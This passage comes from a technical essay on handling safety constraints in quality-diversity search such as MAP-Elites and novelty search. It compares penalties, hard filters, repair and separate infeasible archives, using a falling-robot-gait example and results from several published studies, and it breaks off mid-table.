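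Before the search reaches cell 5, cells 1 to 4 are full and the program draws parents uniformly from them, so the falling gait supplies a quarter of the parents. Once a running gait fills cell 5, that share drops to a fifth, but only because there are more cells to draw from. In a large archive where 300 of 1,000 filled cells are wholly unsafe, 30 percent of parents will be unsafe whatever the value of λ.

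A penalty does affect which unsafe gait occupies the cell. If another falling gait has quality 0.7 and violation 0.05, it takes cell 4 once λ exceeds about 1.33. Parents drawn from that cell then violate the constraint less, and their children may be more likely to be safe, but the cell supplies as many unsafe parents as before.

This result conflicts with the usual formal statement of the problem. *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems* (Brevault and Balesdent, 2023) defines the goal as finding, for every niche, the best solution that meets all the constraints. By that definition, a wholly unsafe niche should end up empty. A penalised search instead looks for the solution with the highest f(x) − λ · v(x) in each niche, so it fills every niche that it can reach, including wholly unsafe ones.

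### Two changes that give the penalty more effect

One remedy is an admission threshold, a minimum score for entering even an empty cell. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) introduces CMA-MAE, an algorithm that keeps a threshold for each cell. A solution enters only if its score is above the threshold, which starts at a minimum that the user sets. CMA-MAE is the successor to CMA-ME, which combines MAP-Elites with an optimiser that learns which directions of mutation lead to improvement (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019, *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*).

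With a minimum score of 0, the falling gait in cell 4 is excluded only if 0.9 − 0.2λ is below zero, so λ must exceed 4.5. For a gait of the same quality with a violation of only 0.01, λ must exceed 90. Since violations can be arbitrarily small, no value of λ excludes every unsafe gait. The designer can fix this by also subtracting a constant from every unsafe score. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a constant of 1 puts all unsafe scores below the minimum, so the penalty acts as a hard filter on storage.

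CMA-MAE's threshold has a side effect that matters for safety. When a solution of score f enters, the threshold t moves only part of the way towards it:

t ← (1 − α) · t + α · f

Fontaine and Nikolaidis set α to 0.01 in their main experiments. If a safe gait with a score of 0.6 enters a cell whose threshold is 0, the threshold rises to just 0.006. An unsafe gait with a penalised score of 0.1 can then replace the safe one. The slow rise keeps the search in promising regions for longer. Fontaine and Nikolaidis kept the best solution from each cell for their comparisons, but CMA-MAE restarts its search from solutions in the working archive, which now contains the unsafe gait.

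The other remedy is to let the score influence which gaits become parents. Suppose the safe gaits in cells 1 to 3 each score 0.6, the falling gait is in cell 4, and a gait's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, with negative scores counting as zero.

| λ | Falling gait's score | Share of parents, uniform draw | Share of parents, draw weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 25% | 33% |
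| 1.5 | 0.6 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 25% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 25% | 5% |
| 5 | −0.1 | 25% | 0% |

With a weighted draw, the penalty reduces the falling gait's share of offspring. But if the penalty is weak, the gait still scores well because it is fast, so it gets a larger share than it would under a uniform draw. Weighting also gives safe, low-quality gaits fewer offspring, and Calamita and colleagues found that a strong preference for high scorers can narrow the search.

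Some recent systems don't draw parents uniformly. *MGPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for proteins, includes a version of MAP-Elites that takes the elites of a four-by-four grid in descending order of reward until it has enough parents. A heavy penalty would move an unsafe elite to the end of that order, but it could still be selected if there were enough parent slots. With 16 slots and 12 occupied cells, every elite is selected.

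*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses MAP-Elites Success, a variant that gives priority as parents to solutions that pass a yes-or-no test of task success. If the test also covered safety, safe elites would get priority regardless of their scores. This would apply Deb's first rule to parent selection, where it works even if an unsafe elite has no competitor in its cell.

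### Penalties in a search for tabletop layouts

*Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) relies on penalties inside CMA-ME. The goal is to arrange objects on a table so that a robot arm, steered by a person with a joystick, can quickly infer which object the person is reaching for. A layout's score measures how well the robot can tell the objects apart in the worst case. The archive is a grid of 400 cells, organised by the average distance between objects and the group's distance from the centre of the workspace.

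Every layout is supposed to keep the objects within bounds, at least 12 cm from each other and at least 15 cm from the robot's hand. The search subtracts a penalty for breaking these limits, with the aim of "discouraging infeasible layouts from entering the archive". The stronger claim in the main text is that the constraints ensure archived layouts are physically realisable and safe.

Penalties alone cannot keep unsafe layouts out of the archive. In CMA-ME, as Fontaine and colleagues define it, a solution enters an empty cell whatever its fitness. Fontaine and Nikolaidis show that CMA-ME is equivalent to CMA-MAE with α = 1 and an arbitrarily low minimum score, which implies the same rule. So a layout with two objects 5 cm apart will enter if it is the first to reach its cell. It will stay until a layout with a higher penalised score replaces it, and in a mixed cell that replacement may well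 be safe.

CMA-ME can even steer the search towards violating layouts. To choose where to search next, it ranks all solutions that opened a new cell above all those that improved an occupied one, and compares scores only within each group. Under this ranking, which Tung and colleagues used, a violating layout that opens a cell ranks above a safe layout that improves an occupied one, however large the penalty. CMA-ME also restarts stalled local searches from randomly chosen elites, which may be violating layouts.

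Safe layouts may be impossible in some cells. If the average distance between objects is below 12 cm, at least one pair must be too close, so any cell in that range can contain only unsafe layouts. Tung and colleagues used 10,000 random layouts to set the grid's range, but they do not specify whether those layouts obeyed the limits. The search filled between 374 and 400 cells in each of six scenes. They report no penalty weight, admission threshold or count of violating layouts, so the number of unsafe elites could be zero or substantial.

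The main experiments are less exposed to this problem because they use only the best layout from each archive, and the robot's grasps are checked separately for reachability and collisions. Anyone who follows the paper's suggestion to choose among the stored alternatives faces the risk. Checking the distances in all 400 layouts beforehand would take a computer almost no time.

In the hardest scene, with eight objects to choose from, even the best layout scored −0.99, so an admission threshold of 0 would have left that scene's archive empty. The threshold would have to be lower than the scores of useful safe layouts, and the penalty would have to be large enough to push every violating layout below it.

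### Penalties in novelty search

Novelty search measures only a solution's average distance from its nearest neighbours, so there is no quality score from which to subtract a penalty. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius note in *Constrained Novelty Search* that a designer could apply the penalty in two places, and that it is unclear which is right.

The designer could subtract a safety penalty from an unsafe solution's own novelty. Falling gaits would then be selected as parents less often, but they would still count as neighbours when the novelty of other gaits is calculated. Suppose a safe gait's nearest neighbours are all falling gaits at a distance of 0.1, while the nearest safe gaits are at 0.4. Its novelty is 0.1, although no other safe gait behaves much like it. The search would pass over the first safe gait in an area it had explored only by falling, which is the kind of discovery the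 designer most wants.

Alternatively, the designer could adjust the distance between a safe solution and its unsafe neighbours. Shortening it penalises safe gaits near unsafe ones, which pushes the search away from the edge of the safe region, where many of the best solutions lie. Lengthening it rewards those gaits and draws the search towards the edge, but this also produces more children that fall.

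Novelty scores also shrink during a run, because neighbours get closer as the archive fills. A penalty with a constant weight therefore becomes harsher over time. Early on, a penalty of 0.1 removes a fifth of a novelty score of 0.5, but later it can cancel a score of 0.1. Liapis and colleagues concluded that it is better not to compare safe and unsafe solutions at all, and kept them in separate populations.

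### Where a penalty works well

A fitness penalty takes one line of code and needs no second archive. It also helps guide the search when safe solutions are rare at the start. Where every gait found so far falls over, selection can still favour the ones that tip over less. A rule that gives all unsafe solutions the same score provides no such guidance, so the search has to find a safe one by chance.

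A safety penalty works only if it reflects the size of the violation. Coello Coello cites work by Richardson and colleagues, who found that penalties based on distance from feasibility do better than penalties based on the number of broken constraints. When a problem has few constraints and few feasible solutions, counting broken constraints is unlikely to lead to any solution. A penalty based on a badly measured tilt will mislead the search.

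Penalties also suit constraints the designer is willing to bend. Fioravanzo and Iacca distinguish hard constraints, which allow no violation, from soft ones, where a small violation may be acceptable in exchange for better performance. If the tilt limit includes a generous margin, a gait that exceeds it by half a degree but walks much faster may be worth keeping in its cell, and λ sets how much extra speed justifies each degree over the limit. Few designers would want to make such a trade-off for a constraint such as "do not fall".

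## What does a hard filter stop, and what does it cost?

A hard filter rejects any candidate that breaks the constraint, no matter how high its score and even if its cell is empty. In the five-cell example, this keeps cell 4 empty. No finite penalty can do that, because the cell has no safe gait to replace the falling one.

A filter can keep an unsafe candidate out of the archive, or it can store the candidate but not let it be a parent. Plain MAP-Elites selects all its parents from the archive (*Extract-QD Framework*, 2025), so keeping a candidate out also prevents it from having offspring.

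A filter that applies only to breeding keeps the falling gait in cell 4 on record but never selects it as a parent. This does no harm in a wholly unsafe niche, but in a mixed niche it can be worse than having no filter. Suppose that some gaits in cell 3 fall, and that an unsafe gait of quality 0.9 has replaced a safe one of quality 0.6. The unsafe gait may not breed and the safe gait is gone, so cell 3 supplies no parents. It was also the only cell from which a safe walk could jump straight to a run. A designer who wants to record unsafe solutions should let a safe solution beat an unsafe one for a cell regardless of quality, as Deb's first rule does, or store the unsafe ones separately.

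Novelty search needs a filter on breeding, because its parents come from the current population and not from its archive.

### Minimal criteria novelty search

Lehman and Stanley added such a filter to novelty search in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). They argued that natural evolution is better described as finding many ways to meet the same minimal requirements, survival and reproduction, than as a climb towards higher fitness. In their method, minimal criteria novelty search, the experimenter sets the requirements for the task. Solutions that meet them get their ordinary novelty score, while any that fail score zero and can become parents only if no solution in the population passes.

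If failures count as neighbours, they can still lower the novelty of solutions that pass the filter. In the earlier example, nearby falling gaits reduced a safe gait's novelty to 0.1, although the nearest safe gaits were 0.4 away. A designer could leave failures out of the novelty calculation, which would raise that gait's novelty to 0.4.

Lehman and Stanley compared minimal criteria novelty search with plain novelty search and fitness-based search in two maze navigation tasks. Both tasks had very large behaviour spaces, so plain novelty search could spend a long time on behaviours that didn't help solve the maze. Minimal criteria novelty search solved the mazes more consistently than either of the other methods.

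So a filter can help a search as well as hinder it, because every trial not spent on hopeless parents goes to better ones. But this is weak evidence about safety constraints, because an experimenter can choose minimal criteria to suit the maze, while a safety constraint depends on what would do harm and may block the best route.

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) later dropped both the novelty score and the archive. They evolved mazes and maze-solving agents side by side, and each population had to meet only its own criterion. One run produced a broad range of mazes along with agents that could solve them. Pass-or-fail selection can therefore sustain a lot of variety without ranking the solutions that pass.

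### Before the first solution passes

*Evolution of Self-Organising Behaviours with Novelty Search* (Gomes, 2012) describes two main drawbacks of minimal criteria. Choosing them requires knowledge of the task, and the search is effectively random until some solution meets them. A penalty based on the size of the violation does better on the second, because it still ranks solutions that fail.

The random phase lasts longer when the criterion is more demanding. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) evolved controllers for five robots that had to share a charging station with room for only one at a time. They estimated that about 1 percent of randomly generated controllers kept at least one robot alive to the end in at least one of ten trials. If the criterion were "at least one survivor", a random population of 200 would contain about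 two controllers that pass, with a 13 percent chance of containing none. If it were "all five survive", the random phase could last a very long time.

The usual remedy is to start from a seed, a solution that already meets the criteria, though a separate search may have to evolve one first. A seed can also be fragile, so that most mutations of it fail. If only one child in 1,000 passes, a generation of 200 children has an 82 percent chance of containing none that pass. Unless the algorithm carries the seed over to the next generation, the search then goes back to picking parents at random, and some will be unsafe. MAP-Elites is less exposed to this problem because the seed keeps its cell until a better solution replaces it. The seed can therefore keep producing children until one passes, though most will fail.

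Minimal criteria novelty search also can't guarantee that every ancestor is safe, because its fallback lets failing solutions reproduce when none pass. If a run begins without a safe solution, every lineage starts from an unsafe one. To avoid unsafe ancestors, a designer has to supply a safe starting solution and remove the fallback.

A criterion can also be stricter than it needs to be. In another task, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen scored robots on how close they stayed to the centre of their group. Novelty search found swarms that first spread out to the walls and then gathered by following them. Fitness-based search never settled on such a solution, because spreading out lowers the score. The robots moved well apart in about 5.4 percent of the solutions that novelty search tried and 0.3 percent of those that fitness-based search tried. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen applied no filter in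 this task, but a strict minimum on closeness would exclude the swarms that spread out first.

Safety limits with wide margins cause a similar loss. If a robot falls only when it tilts past 30 degrees and the filter rejects anything past 10, the search loses every gait that tilts more than 10 degrees without falling, along with any gaits it would have reached through them.

### Criteria that tighten during the run

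A criterion can also start out lax and tighten as the population improves. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen had proposed this in 2012 as progressive minimal criteria novelty search. The criterion is a minimum fitness m, which starts at the lowest possible score, so that every solution passes. In each generation, the program finds a chosen percentile v of the population's fitness and moves m part of the way towards it:

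m ← m + max(0, S · (v − m))

In the charging task, v was the median and S was 0.25. If m is 0.2 and the median is 0.6, m rises to 0.3. The value of m never falls. Solutions at or above m keep their novelty scores, and the rest get zero. Because m trails the median, at least half the population can normally breed, so the search avoids the random phase.

The benefit of the progressive criterion depended on the descriptor. When the descriptor included the robots' speed and their distance from the station, plain novelty search kept finding new ways for nearly all the robots to run out of energy. The progressive criterion reached significantly higher fitness over 30 runs and still found the same broad range of behaviours. When the descriptor contained only the number of survivors and their average energy, the two methods did about equally well because there was less irrelevant behaviour to rule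 out.

Results in mazes were much less favourable. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) compared several ways of combining novelty and fitness in six mazes, with 30 runs in each. Fitness measured how close the robot ended up to the exit. In a deceptive maze, the robot has to move away from the exit before it can reach it, so a minimum on closeness removes the solutions that lead there. The progressive criterion beat plain novelty search in two of the less deceptive mazes, did worse in two highly deceptive ones, and was "generally ineffective" overall. The best methods gave novelty and fitness equal weight in a sum or treated them as separate objectives. Both give a low-fitness solution some chance of breeding if it is unusual enough, which may be why they handled deception better.

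The clearest measurement of what such a filter sacrifices comes from *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014). They evolved simulated predator and prey robots together and scored how evenly each search covered the behaviour space. They used the median of each generation as the criterion, without smoothing.

| Average over 30 runs | Novelty only | Novelty with criterion |
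|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all behaviours, predators | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Coverage of all behaviours, prey | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Coverage of high-fitness behaviours, predators | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Coverage of high-fitness behaviours, prey | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Best fitness, predators | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Best fitness, prey | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The criterion reduced coverage somewhat overall, but only negligibly in the regions with good solutions. Gomes and colleagues also tried a laxer criterion at the 25th percentile of fitness and a stricter one at the 75th, and both did worse than the median.

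All these criteria concerned fitness. For safety, a designer could set a limit on violation and lower it during the run by the same formula. But the median violation reaches zero only if at least half the population becomes safe. Even then, moving the limit a quarter of the way to zero each generation leaves about 6 percent of it after ten generations, and the designer eventually has to set it to zero directly. Such a scheme also lets unsafe solutions breed early in the run, so even the safe parents it selects later may descend from unsafe ones.

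### The five-cell example with a filter

The five-cell example is small enough to solve exactly. Suppose a child lands one cell above its parent with probability 0.1, one cell below with probability 0.1, and two cells above with probability 0.001. Otherwise it stays in its parent's cell, and a move off the grid counts as staying. Cells 1 to 3 start filled, every gait in cell 4 falls, and the search picks uniformly among the parents it is allowed to use.

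With the filter, only cells 1 to 3 supply parents until a run appears. The only way to reach cell 5 is a two-cell jump from cell 3. The search picks cell 3 a third of the time, so each evaluation succeeds with probability

(1/3) · 0.001 = 1/3,000

and the first run takes 3,000 evaluations on average. Meanwhile, children keep landing in cell 4, either from one cell below or, rarely, from two. The chance of that is (1/3) · (0.1 + 0.001), or about 3.4 percent per evaluation. Over 3,000 evaluations, it comes to 101 falls. The filter refuses each of these gaits a place, but only after the robot has fallen.

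Without the filter, the search usually fills cell 4 first. It takes about 29 evaluations to fill a new cell, and 99 percent of the time that cell is cell 4. There are then four possible parents, and the chance of reaching cell 5 is

(1/4) · (0.1 + 0.001) = 0.02525

per evaluation, which means about 40 more evaluations. The total is about 69. One fall fills cell 4, and after that, 22.5 percent of all children fall, mostly because the falling gait's own children tend to stay in its cell. That adds about nine more, so the search reaches its first run after about 10 falls.

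Which search is safer depends on when the designer stops. If both run for 1,000 evaluations, the unfiltered search has about 196 falls and the filtered one about 36. Once cell 4 is full, the unfiltered search keeps producing falls at a rate of 20 to 23 percent. The filtered rate is 3.4 percent and rises only to 5 percent after a running gait appears, since that gait can also slow down into cell 4. No solution in the filtered archive has an unsafe ancestor, while 98 percent of the first running gaits in the unfiltered search have a parent that fell.

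But after 1,000 evaluations, the filtered search has only a 28 percent chance of having found a run. If the designer keeps the search going until it finds one, the filtered search has about ten times as many falls as the unfiltered one, because it needs more than 40 times as many trials, even though each trial is safer. On real hardware, it would wreck more robots before finding its first run. Avoiding those falls would take a filter that predicts them before the trial.

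This second result depends heavily on the assumed chance of a two-cell jump. The table shows what happens if it is ten times higher.

| Chance of a two-cell jump | Filter | Average evaluations to reach cell 5 | Average falls on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No | 69 | 9.8 |
| 0.001 | Yes | 3,000 | 101 |
| 0.01 | No | 58 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 300 | 11 |

When the chance of a jump, q, is 0.01, the filtered search still takes about five times as long but has only slightly more falls. It averages 1 + 0.1/q falls before its first run. The two searches have the same number of falls when q is about 0.014, and above that the filtered search has fewer by either way of counting.

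A designer rarely knows q in advance but can estimate it roughly in a simulator. In 5,000 mutations of the gait in cell 3, about five runs would appear if q were 0.001 and about 50 if it were 0.01. If no runs appear, a filter might leave cell 5 empty for the whole search.

In addition to what the example shows, a filter keeps unsafe ancestry from spreading back into niches that the search had already filled safely. Without one, a falling gait's children can land in cell 3 as well as cell 5, and a child that outscores the walk already in cell 3 replaces it. The filter prevents this, so cell 3 holds only descendants of the original walks.

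### Repairing unsafe candidates

A filter discards a candidate even when one small change would make it safe. With repair, a program alters the candidate until it meets the constraint, and the search then treats the result like any other child.

This is easiest when the constraint is a set of explicit rules. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes an example with kitchen layouts for the video game Overcooked, where two agents prepare a meal together. A generative model proposed the layouts, and some were invalid. A mixed-integer program, a standard tool for optimising under exact constraints, then found a layout that satisfied the rules with as few edits as possible. The same method would suit the tabletop layouts of Tung and colleagues, since a program can move two objects until they are 12 cm apart.

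No such rule exists for a gait that falls. The program has to try changes and simulate them, so repair is itself a search. *Evolutionary Level Repair* (2025) used two algorithms to search for repairs to broken game levels. An evolution strategy looked for playable levels that changed the original as little as possible, and it needed very few changes. MAP-Elites sorted its repairs by features such as the number of ropes and ladders, and filled 68 percent of the cells in its archive. The same broken level can have many repairs, and a program that always picks the smallest change will miss most of them. It will also tend to leave the candidate just inside the safe region, where the next mutation may well break it again.

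Repair can replace an unsafe stepping stone if some of the repaired candidates land on the far side of the gap. In the five-cell example, suppose that a program turns one falling gait in ten into a run and the rest into brisk walks. With the original jump probability of 0.001, the chance of reaching cell 5 becomes

(1/3) · (0.1 · 0.101 + 0.001) = 0.0037

per evaluation. The first run then takes about 270 evaluations and nine falls, though this leaves out any falls during the repair itself. The search has about as many falls as it would with no filter, and only safe gaits breed. If the program turned every fall into a walk, repair would not bring cell 5 any closer.

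This works only if the search stores the repaired genome. In some systems it may be easier to keep the original genome and repair its output each time, for instance when the genome is the input to a generative model and the program edits only the finished layout. Mutation then keeps copying a genome that is unsafe without repair, and anyone who later uses the collection has to run the repair step too.

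Even a repaired genome comes mostly from the unsafe draft. This hardly matters if the draft's only fault was that two objects stood too close together. But if the draft had a second fault that the constraint does not cover, the repair will probably leave it in place, and the repaired solution can pass it on to its offspring.

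## Can unsafe solutions be kept in a separate archive?

A hard filter that rejects the falling gait in cell 4 also stops the search from using that gait to reach cell 5. The designer could instead store falling gaits in a separate archive and breed from both archives. An unsafe gait then can't take a safe gait's cell, however fast it is, but any of its children that stay upright can enter the safe archive. The search can still reach cell 5 this way, but the designer must accept that most running gaits found there will have ancestors that fell.

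### Two populations that compete on different things

Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008) studied this kind of separation in ordinary constrained optimisation, in *On a Feasible-Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) genetic algorithm for constrained optimization*. FI-2Pop divides its solutions into a feasible and an infeasible population, and each generation has four steps:

1. Pick parents within each population. Feasible solutions compete on quality, and infeasible ones on how little they break the constraints.
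2. Breed feasible parents with each other, and infeasible parents with each other.
3. Test each child and put it in the population that matches its result, whatever its parents were.
4. If a population has outgrown its limit, remove its worst members.

The two populations exchange genetic material only when feasible parents produce an infeasible child, or the reverse. Like Deb's rules, the algorithm needs no penalty weight. Selection moves the infeasible population towards the edge of the feasible region, where the best feasible solution often lies.

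In FI-2Pop, feasible and infeasible solutions mate separately, so a feasible lineage can stay entirely feasible as long as it never mates with a migrant or a migrant's descendant. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2013) describes the Two Sexes evolution strategy, which instead requires a feasible solution to mate with an infeasible one, so every child has an unsafe parent.

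### Giving each niche an unsafe elite

FI-MAP-Elites applies the same idea to QD search, using two grids of elites. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis introduced it in *A General-Purpose Expressive Algorithm for Room-based Environments* to generate floor plans for game levels. The designer lists the rooms, their areas and the doors between them, and the search looks for layouts that match. A layout is feasible if it meets eight constraints. An infeasible layout receives the average of eight marks, each between 0 and 1. For example, a layout with three of its four doors in place gets 0.75 for doors, whereas a simple count of satisfied constraints would treat one missing door and four missing doors alike.

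Sfikas and colleagues tested 34 room plans on square, hexagonal and irregular grids, with 10 runs of 524,288 evaluations for each combination. On the irregular grid, which evolved along with the layout, only 12 percent of runs had a feasible layout among their first 100 random ones. Finding the first feasible layout took 4,370 evaluations on average. Yet by the end, feasible layouts filled 53 percent of the 256 cells, compared with 38 percent on the square grid and 37 percent on the hexagonal grid, where feasible layouts were much easier to find. So the method can start with no safe solutions and still build a varied collection of them. It is unclear how much the infeasible archive contributed, because every mutation ended with a repair step and the study included no runs without the archive for comparison.

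Once both archives have entries, FI-MAP-Elites alternates between them when choosing parents, so half come from each regardless of how many elites they hold. With 10 safe and 990 unsafe elites, this raises the share of safe parents to 50 percent, from the 1 percent expected if parents were drawn uniformly from all elites. With 700 safe and 300 unsafe elites, it lowers the share from 70 percent to 50 percent. Alternating therefore helps most when safe solutions are scarce and hinders the search when they are plentiful.

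An older design, Constrained MAP-Elites, keeps a feasible and an infeasible population in each cell. *Talakat* (2018) introduced it to generate levels for bullet hell games, in which the player dodges dense patterns of bullets. Plain MAP-Elites had produced poor results because some level scripts created millions of bullet sources in a fraction of a second, which slowed the search. A feasible level had to stay below a maximum number of sources and show at least ten bullets in more than half its frames. Each cell held up to 50 levels across both populations and discarded infeasible levels first when it exceeded that limit.

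Under this shared limit, a mixed niche loses its infeasible levels once it has 50 feasible ones, while a wholly unsafe niche can keep 50 infeasible levels indefinitely. The search picks a random cell and then a parent within it, so infeasible parents increasingly come from niches that contain nothing safe. In the five-cell example, cell 4 would supply a quarter of the parents once it was full, as in plain MAP-Elites.

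Khalifa, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Computational Level Design*, gave the two populations separate limits, so feasible solutions never crowd out infeasible ones. They generated short scenes for Super Mario Bros., sorted them into cells by the moves a playthrough used, and stored up to 20 infeasible scenes and one feasible scene in each cell. The shared limit is better for a designer who wants breeding from unsafe solutions to fade as a niche becomes safe.

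According to Sfikas and colleagues, FI-MAP-Elites is almost equivalent to Constrained MAP-Elites with one feasible and one infeasible solution per cell. One difference is that FI-MAP-Elites can use different descriptors for its feasible and infeasible grids. For example, a designer could sort safe gaits by speed and falling gaits by the way they fall.

Keeping only the least unsafe solution in a niche can discard a more useful parent. Cell 4 might contain a gait close to walking that tips slightly and one close to running that tips a lot. FI-MAP-Elites would keep the gait close to walking, although the other is more likely to produce offspring that run. Finer niches would help by giving each gait its own cell.

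### Using the violation as the descriptor

Fioravanzo and Iacca use constraint violations as the map's descriptor, so safe and unsafe solutions fall into different cells without a second archive. Each cell keeps the best-performing solution at its level of violation, whereas FI-MAP-Elites keeps the infeasible solution closest to feasibility. Their method therefore does less to guide the search towards safe solutions.

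Fioravanzo and Iacca tested MAP-Elites on 18 benchmark problems, with 25 runs on each. In the 10-variable versions, it found a feasible solution in every run on five of the six problems that had only inequality constraints. It never found one on several problems with equality constraints, while two leading specialised algorithms succeeded in every run on nearly all 18 problems.

The layout of the map may be part of the reason. With two inequality constraints and five intervals for each, the map has 25 cells, of which one is feasible. With two inequality and two equality constraints, it has 625 cells, of which four are feasible. If every cell were full, a uniform draw would pick a feasible parent 4 percent of the time on the smaller map and 0.64 percent on the larger. Equality constraints are also hard to satisfy in themselves, so the layout can't explain the whole difference. But Fioravanzo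 and Iacca warn that using too many evaluations on infeasible solutions will make feasible ones hard to find, and they suggest a tolerance that shrinks during the run.

With only inequality constraints, such a map ends with at most one safe solution. To keep a variety of safe solutions, a designer would have to add violation as an extra axis to an ordinary grid of behaviours. With five levels of violation, each speed niche could hold one safe gait and four unsafe ones, so up to 80 percent of parents drawn uniformly would be unsafe. With two levels, safe and unsafe, the grid would store the same kinds of elites as FI-MAP-Elites.

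### Valuing an unsafe parent by its safe children

A small violation is only a rough sign that an unsafe solution will have good safe children. Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, replaced it with a more direct measure. Their program records how often each infeasible parent has feasible children and how fit those children are. In the version that did best without a grid, an infeasible parent's value is

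(chance that a child is feasible) · (average fitness of its feasible children)

Suppose that 10 percent of one falling gait's children stay upright, with an average quality of 0.9, while 20 percent of another's do, with an average quality of 0.3. Multiplying the two numbers gives values of 0.09 and 0.06, so the first gait is the better parent even if it tips further. A neural network is trained on these records to estimate the value of infeasible solutions that have few or no children.

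Gallotta and colleagues used the method to design spaceships for the game Space Engineers, with 20 runs of 50 generations for each variant. In ordinary FI-2Pop, it raised the best feasible fitness from 2.89 to 2.97. In Constrained MAP-Elites, it made almost no difference when the search chose cells at random. When the search favoured the fittest cells, average fitness rose from 1.29 to 1.88, but coverage fell from 6.2 to 4.3 percent of the grid. No run combined this preference with the ordinary violation ranking, so the preference alone may account for the gain in fitness.

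The method needs infeasible parents that often have feasible children, because it learns only from those children. It also ignores the size of the violation, so a gait that throws the robot down a flight of stairs could outrank one that stumbles if its upright children are faster. If unsafe ancestry is itself a concern, this measure adds to the problem, since it favours the unsafe parents most likely to leave descendants in the safe archive.

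### Evidence from game maps

Novelty search provides better evidence on whether an infeasible population helps. Liapis and colleagues evolved sketches of strategy-game maps made of passable ground, obstacles, bases and resources. A feasible map needs an allowed number of bases and resources, with passable paths connecting them. About 30,000 of a million random 64-tile maps were feasible, compared with only 13 of a million random 256-tile maps.

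They introduced feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) and feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS). FINS rewards feasible maps for novelty and infeasible maps for being close to feasible. FI2NS rewards novelty in both populations, but compares each map only with others in its own population. The table compares both methods with plain novelty search and minimal criteria novelty search, which gives every infeasible map a score of zero. Each run had 100 maps and lasted 100 generations, and nearly all children came from recombining two parents. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between two feasible maps.

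| Method | Large maps: runs that found a feasible map | Small maps: feasible at the end, out of 100 | Small maps: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain novelty search | 14 of 20 | 16 | 0.52 |
| Minimal criteria | 3 of 20 | 97 | 0.40 |
| FINS | 20 of 20 | 40 | 0.43 |
| FI2NS | 14 of 20 | 21 | 0.52 |

On large maps, minimal criteria search did about as well as random guessing. A run produces about 10,000 maps. If 13 in a million maps are feasible, about 12 percent of random runs, or two to three in 20, would find at least one. FINS could compare infeasible maps by how many paths were missing, and it found its first feasible map after about eight generations.

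Small maps were easy enough that a random starting population contained about three feasible ones. Minimal criteria search then filled nearly the whole population with feasible maps, but these were less diverse. FINS had a small advantage in diversity and FI2NS a larger one, but plain novelty search was just as diverse without separating feasible from infeasible maps. Separation therefore added little when the constraint was easy to meet.

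In FI-2Pop, each population produces as many children as it has members, so a small feasible population tends to stay small. Liapis and colleagues therefore tried guaranteeing the feasible population at least half of all children. On small maps, this raised FINS from 40 feasible maps to 52 and its diversity from 0.43 to 0.47. In their longer study, with 50 runs per method, the guarantee raised FI2NS from about one feasible large map to 44. FI-MAP-Elites provides much the same guarantee by alternating between feasible and infeasible parents.

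FINS had a smaller advantage when children came from mutation alone. Every method then found feasible large maps in all 20 runs, though FINS took about eight generations and minimal criteria search took about 20. Since MAP-Elites often uses mutation without crossover, the gap between 3 and 20 successful runs may not appear there.

Starting with a safe solution further reduced the advantage of keeping a separate infeasible population. In the longer study, Liapis and colleagues put one handmade feasible map into the first population. On large maps with mutation alone, minimal criteria search reached a diversity of 0.49, against 0.47 for both FINS and FI2NS, and ended with nearly twice as many feasible maps. The infeasible populations still helped with recombination, where diversity was 0.27 for minimal criteria search, 0.36 for FINS and 0.43 for FI2NS.

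The geometry of the task helps explain why the search didn't need unsafe parents. Removing an obstacle never blocks a path, so any feasible map can lose its obstacles one at a time and stay feasible. Another feasible map can then be built from the empty one by adding obstacles one at a time. For a given number of bases and resources, the feasible region is therefore connected. Minimal criteria search failed on large maps because it couldn't find a feasible map to start from. A safe starting gait wouldn't be enough for a robot whose walks and runs lie in separate feasible regions, because the search would still have to cross the infeasible region between them.

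Splitting the population can also reduce diversity when the population is small. With only 20 large maps in total and mutation alone, minimal criteria search reached significantly higher diversity than the two-population methods. Splitting could have the same effect in an archive with few cells or in a short run.

### A direct test of unsafe parents

*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of MAP-Elites that differ only in which solutions may breed. The method controls a machine by learning a model of how it moves. At every time step, it uses the model to predict what each of 100 policies (small neural networks that choose actions) would do over the next ten steps. The machine performs the first action of the best policy, and the planning starts again.

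Both versions keep the policy with the lowest safety cost in each cell and break ties by reward. Safe MAP-Elites breeds only from policies with a predicted cost of zero, adding random policies if there are too few. Pareto Safe MAP-Elites gives priority to parents that no other policy beats on both reward and cost, so a costly policy with a high reward can breed. Neither version has a separate archive for unsafe policies, but comparing the two is directly relevant to whether unsafe policies are useful as parents.

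Paolo and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In one, a pendulum must swing upright without passing through a forbidden band of angles. In the other, a two-link arm called the Acrobot must raise its tip as high as possible without exceeding a height limit. The unsafe rate is the percentage of time steps spent in the forbidden zone. Higher rewards are better, and the ± values are 90 percent confidence intervals.

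| Planner | Pendulum reward | Pendulum unsafe rate | Acrobot reward | Acrobot unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
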